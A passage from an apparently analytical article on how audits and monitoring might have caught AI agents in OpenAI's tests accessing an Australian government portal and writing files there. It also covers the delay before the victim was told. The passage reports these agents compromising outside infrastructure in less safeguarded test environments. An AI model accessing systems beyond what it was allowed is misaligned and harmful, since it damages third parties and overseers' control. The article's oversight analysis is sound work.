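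On the Australian side, a logging audit might have found that the portal didn't record refused requests, or that nobody reviewed the records. A continuous check for files written by outside visitors would have been a more direct test, if the portal logged such events. The government hasn't said what its logs contained, so this too is inference.

An audit of the public ChatGPT service would have been of little use for either company's tests. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. The auditor has to examine the environments where the developer runs models with fewer safeguards, including partners' environments.

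Faster detection would also have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI learned of the access in August, but Australia didn't hear about it until 10 September. Better monitoring of the agents wouldn't have shortened that wait, but a conventional auditor could have checked beforehand whether OpenAI had a deadline for telling victims, a person responsible for meeting it and a way to find the right contact.
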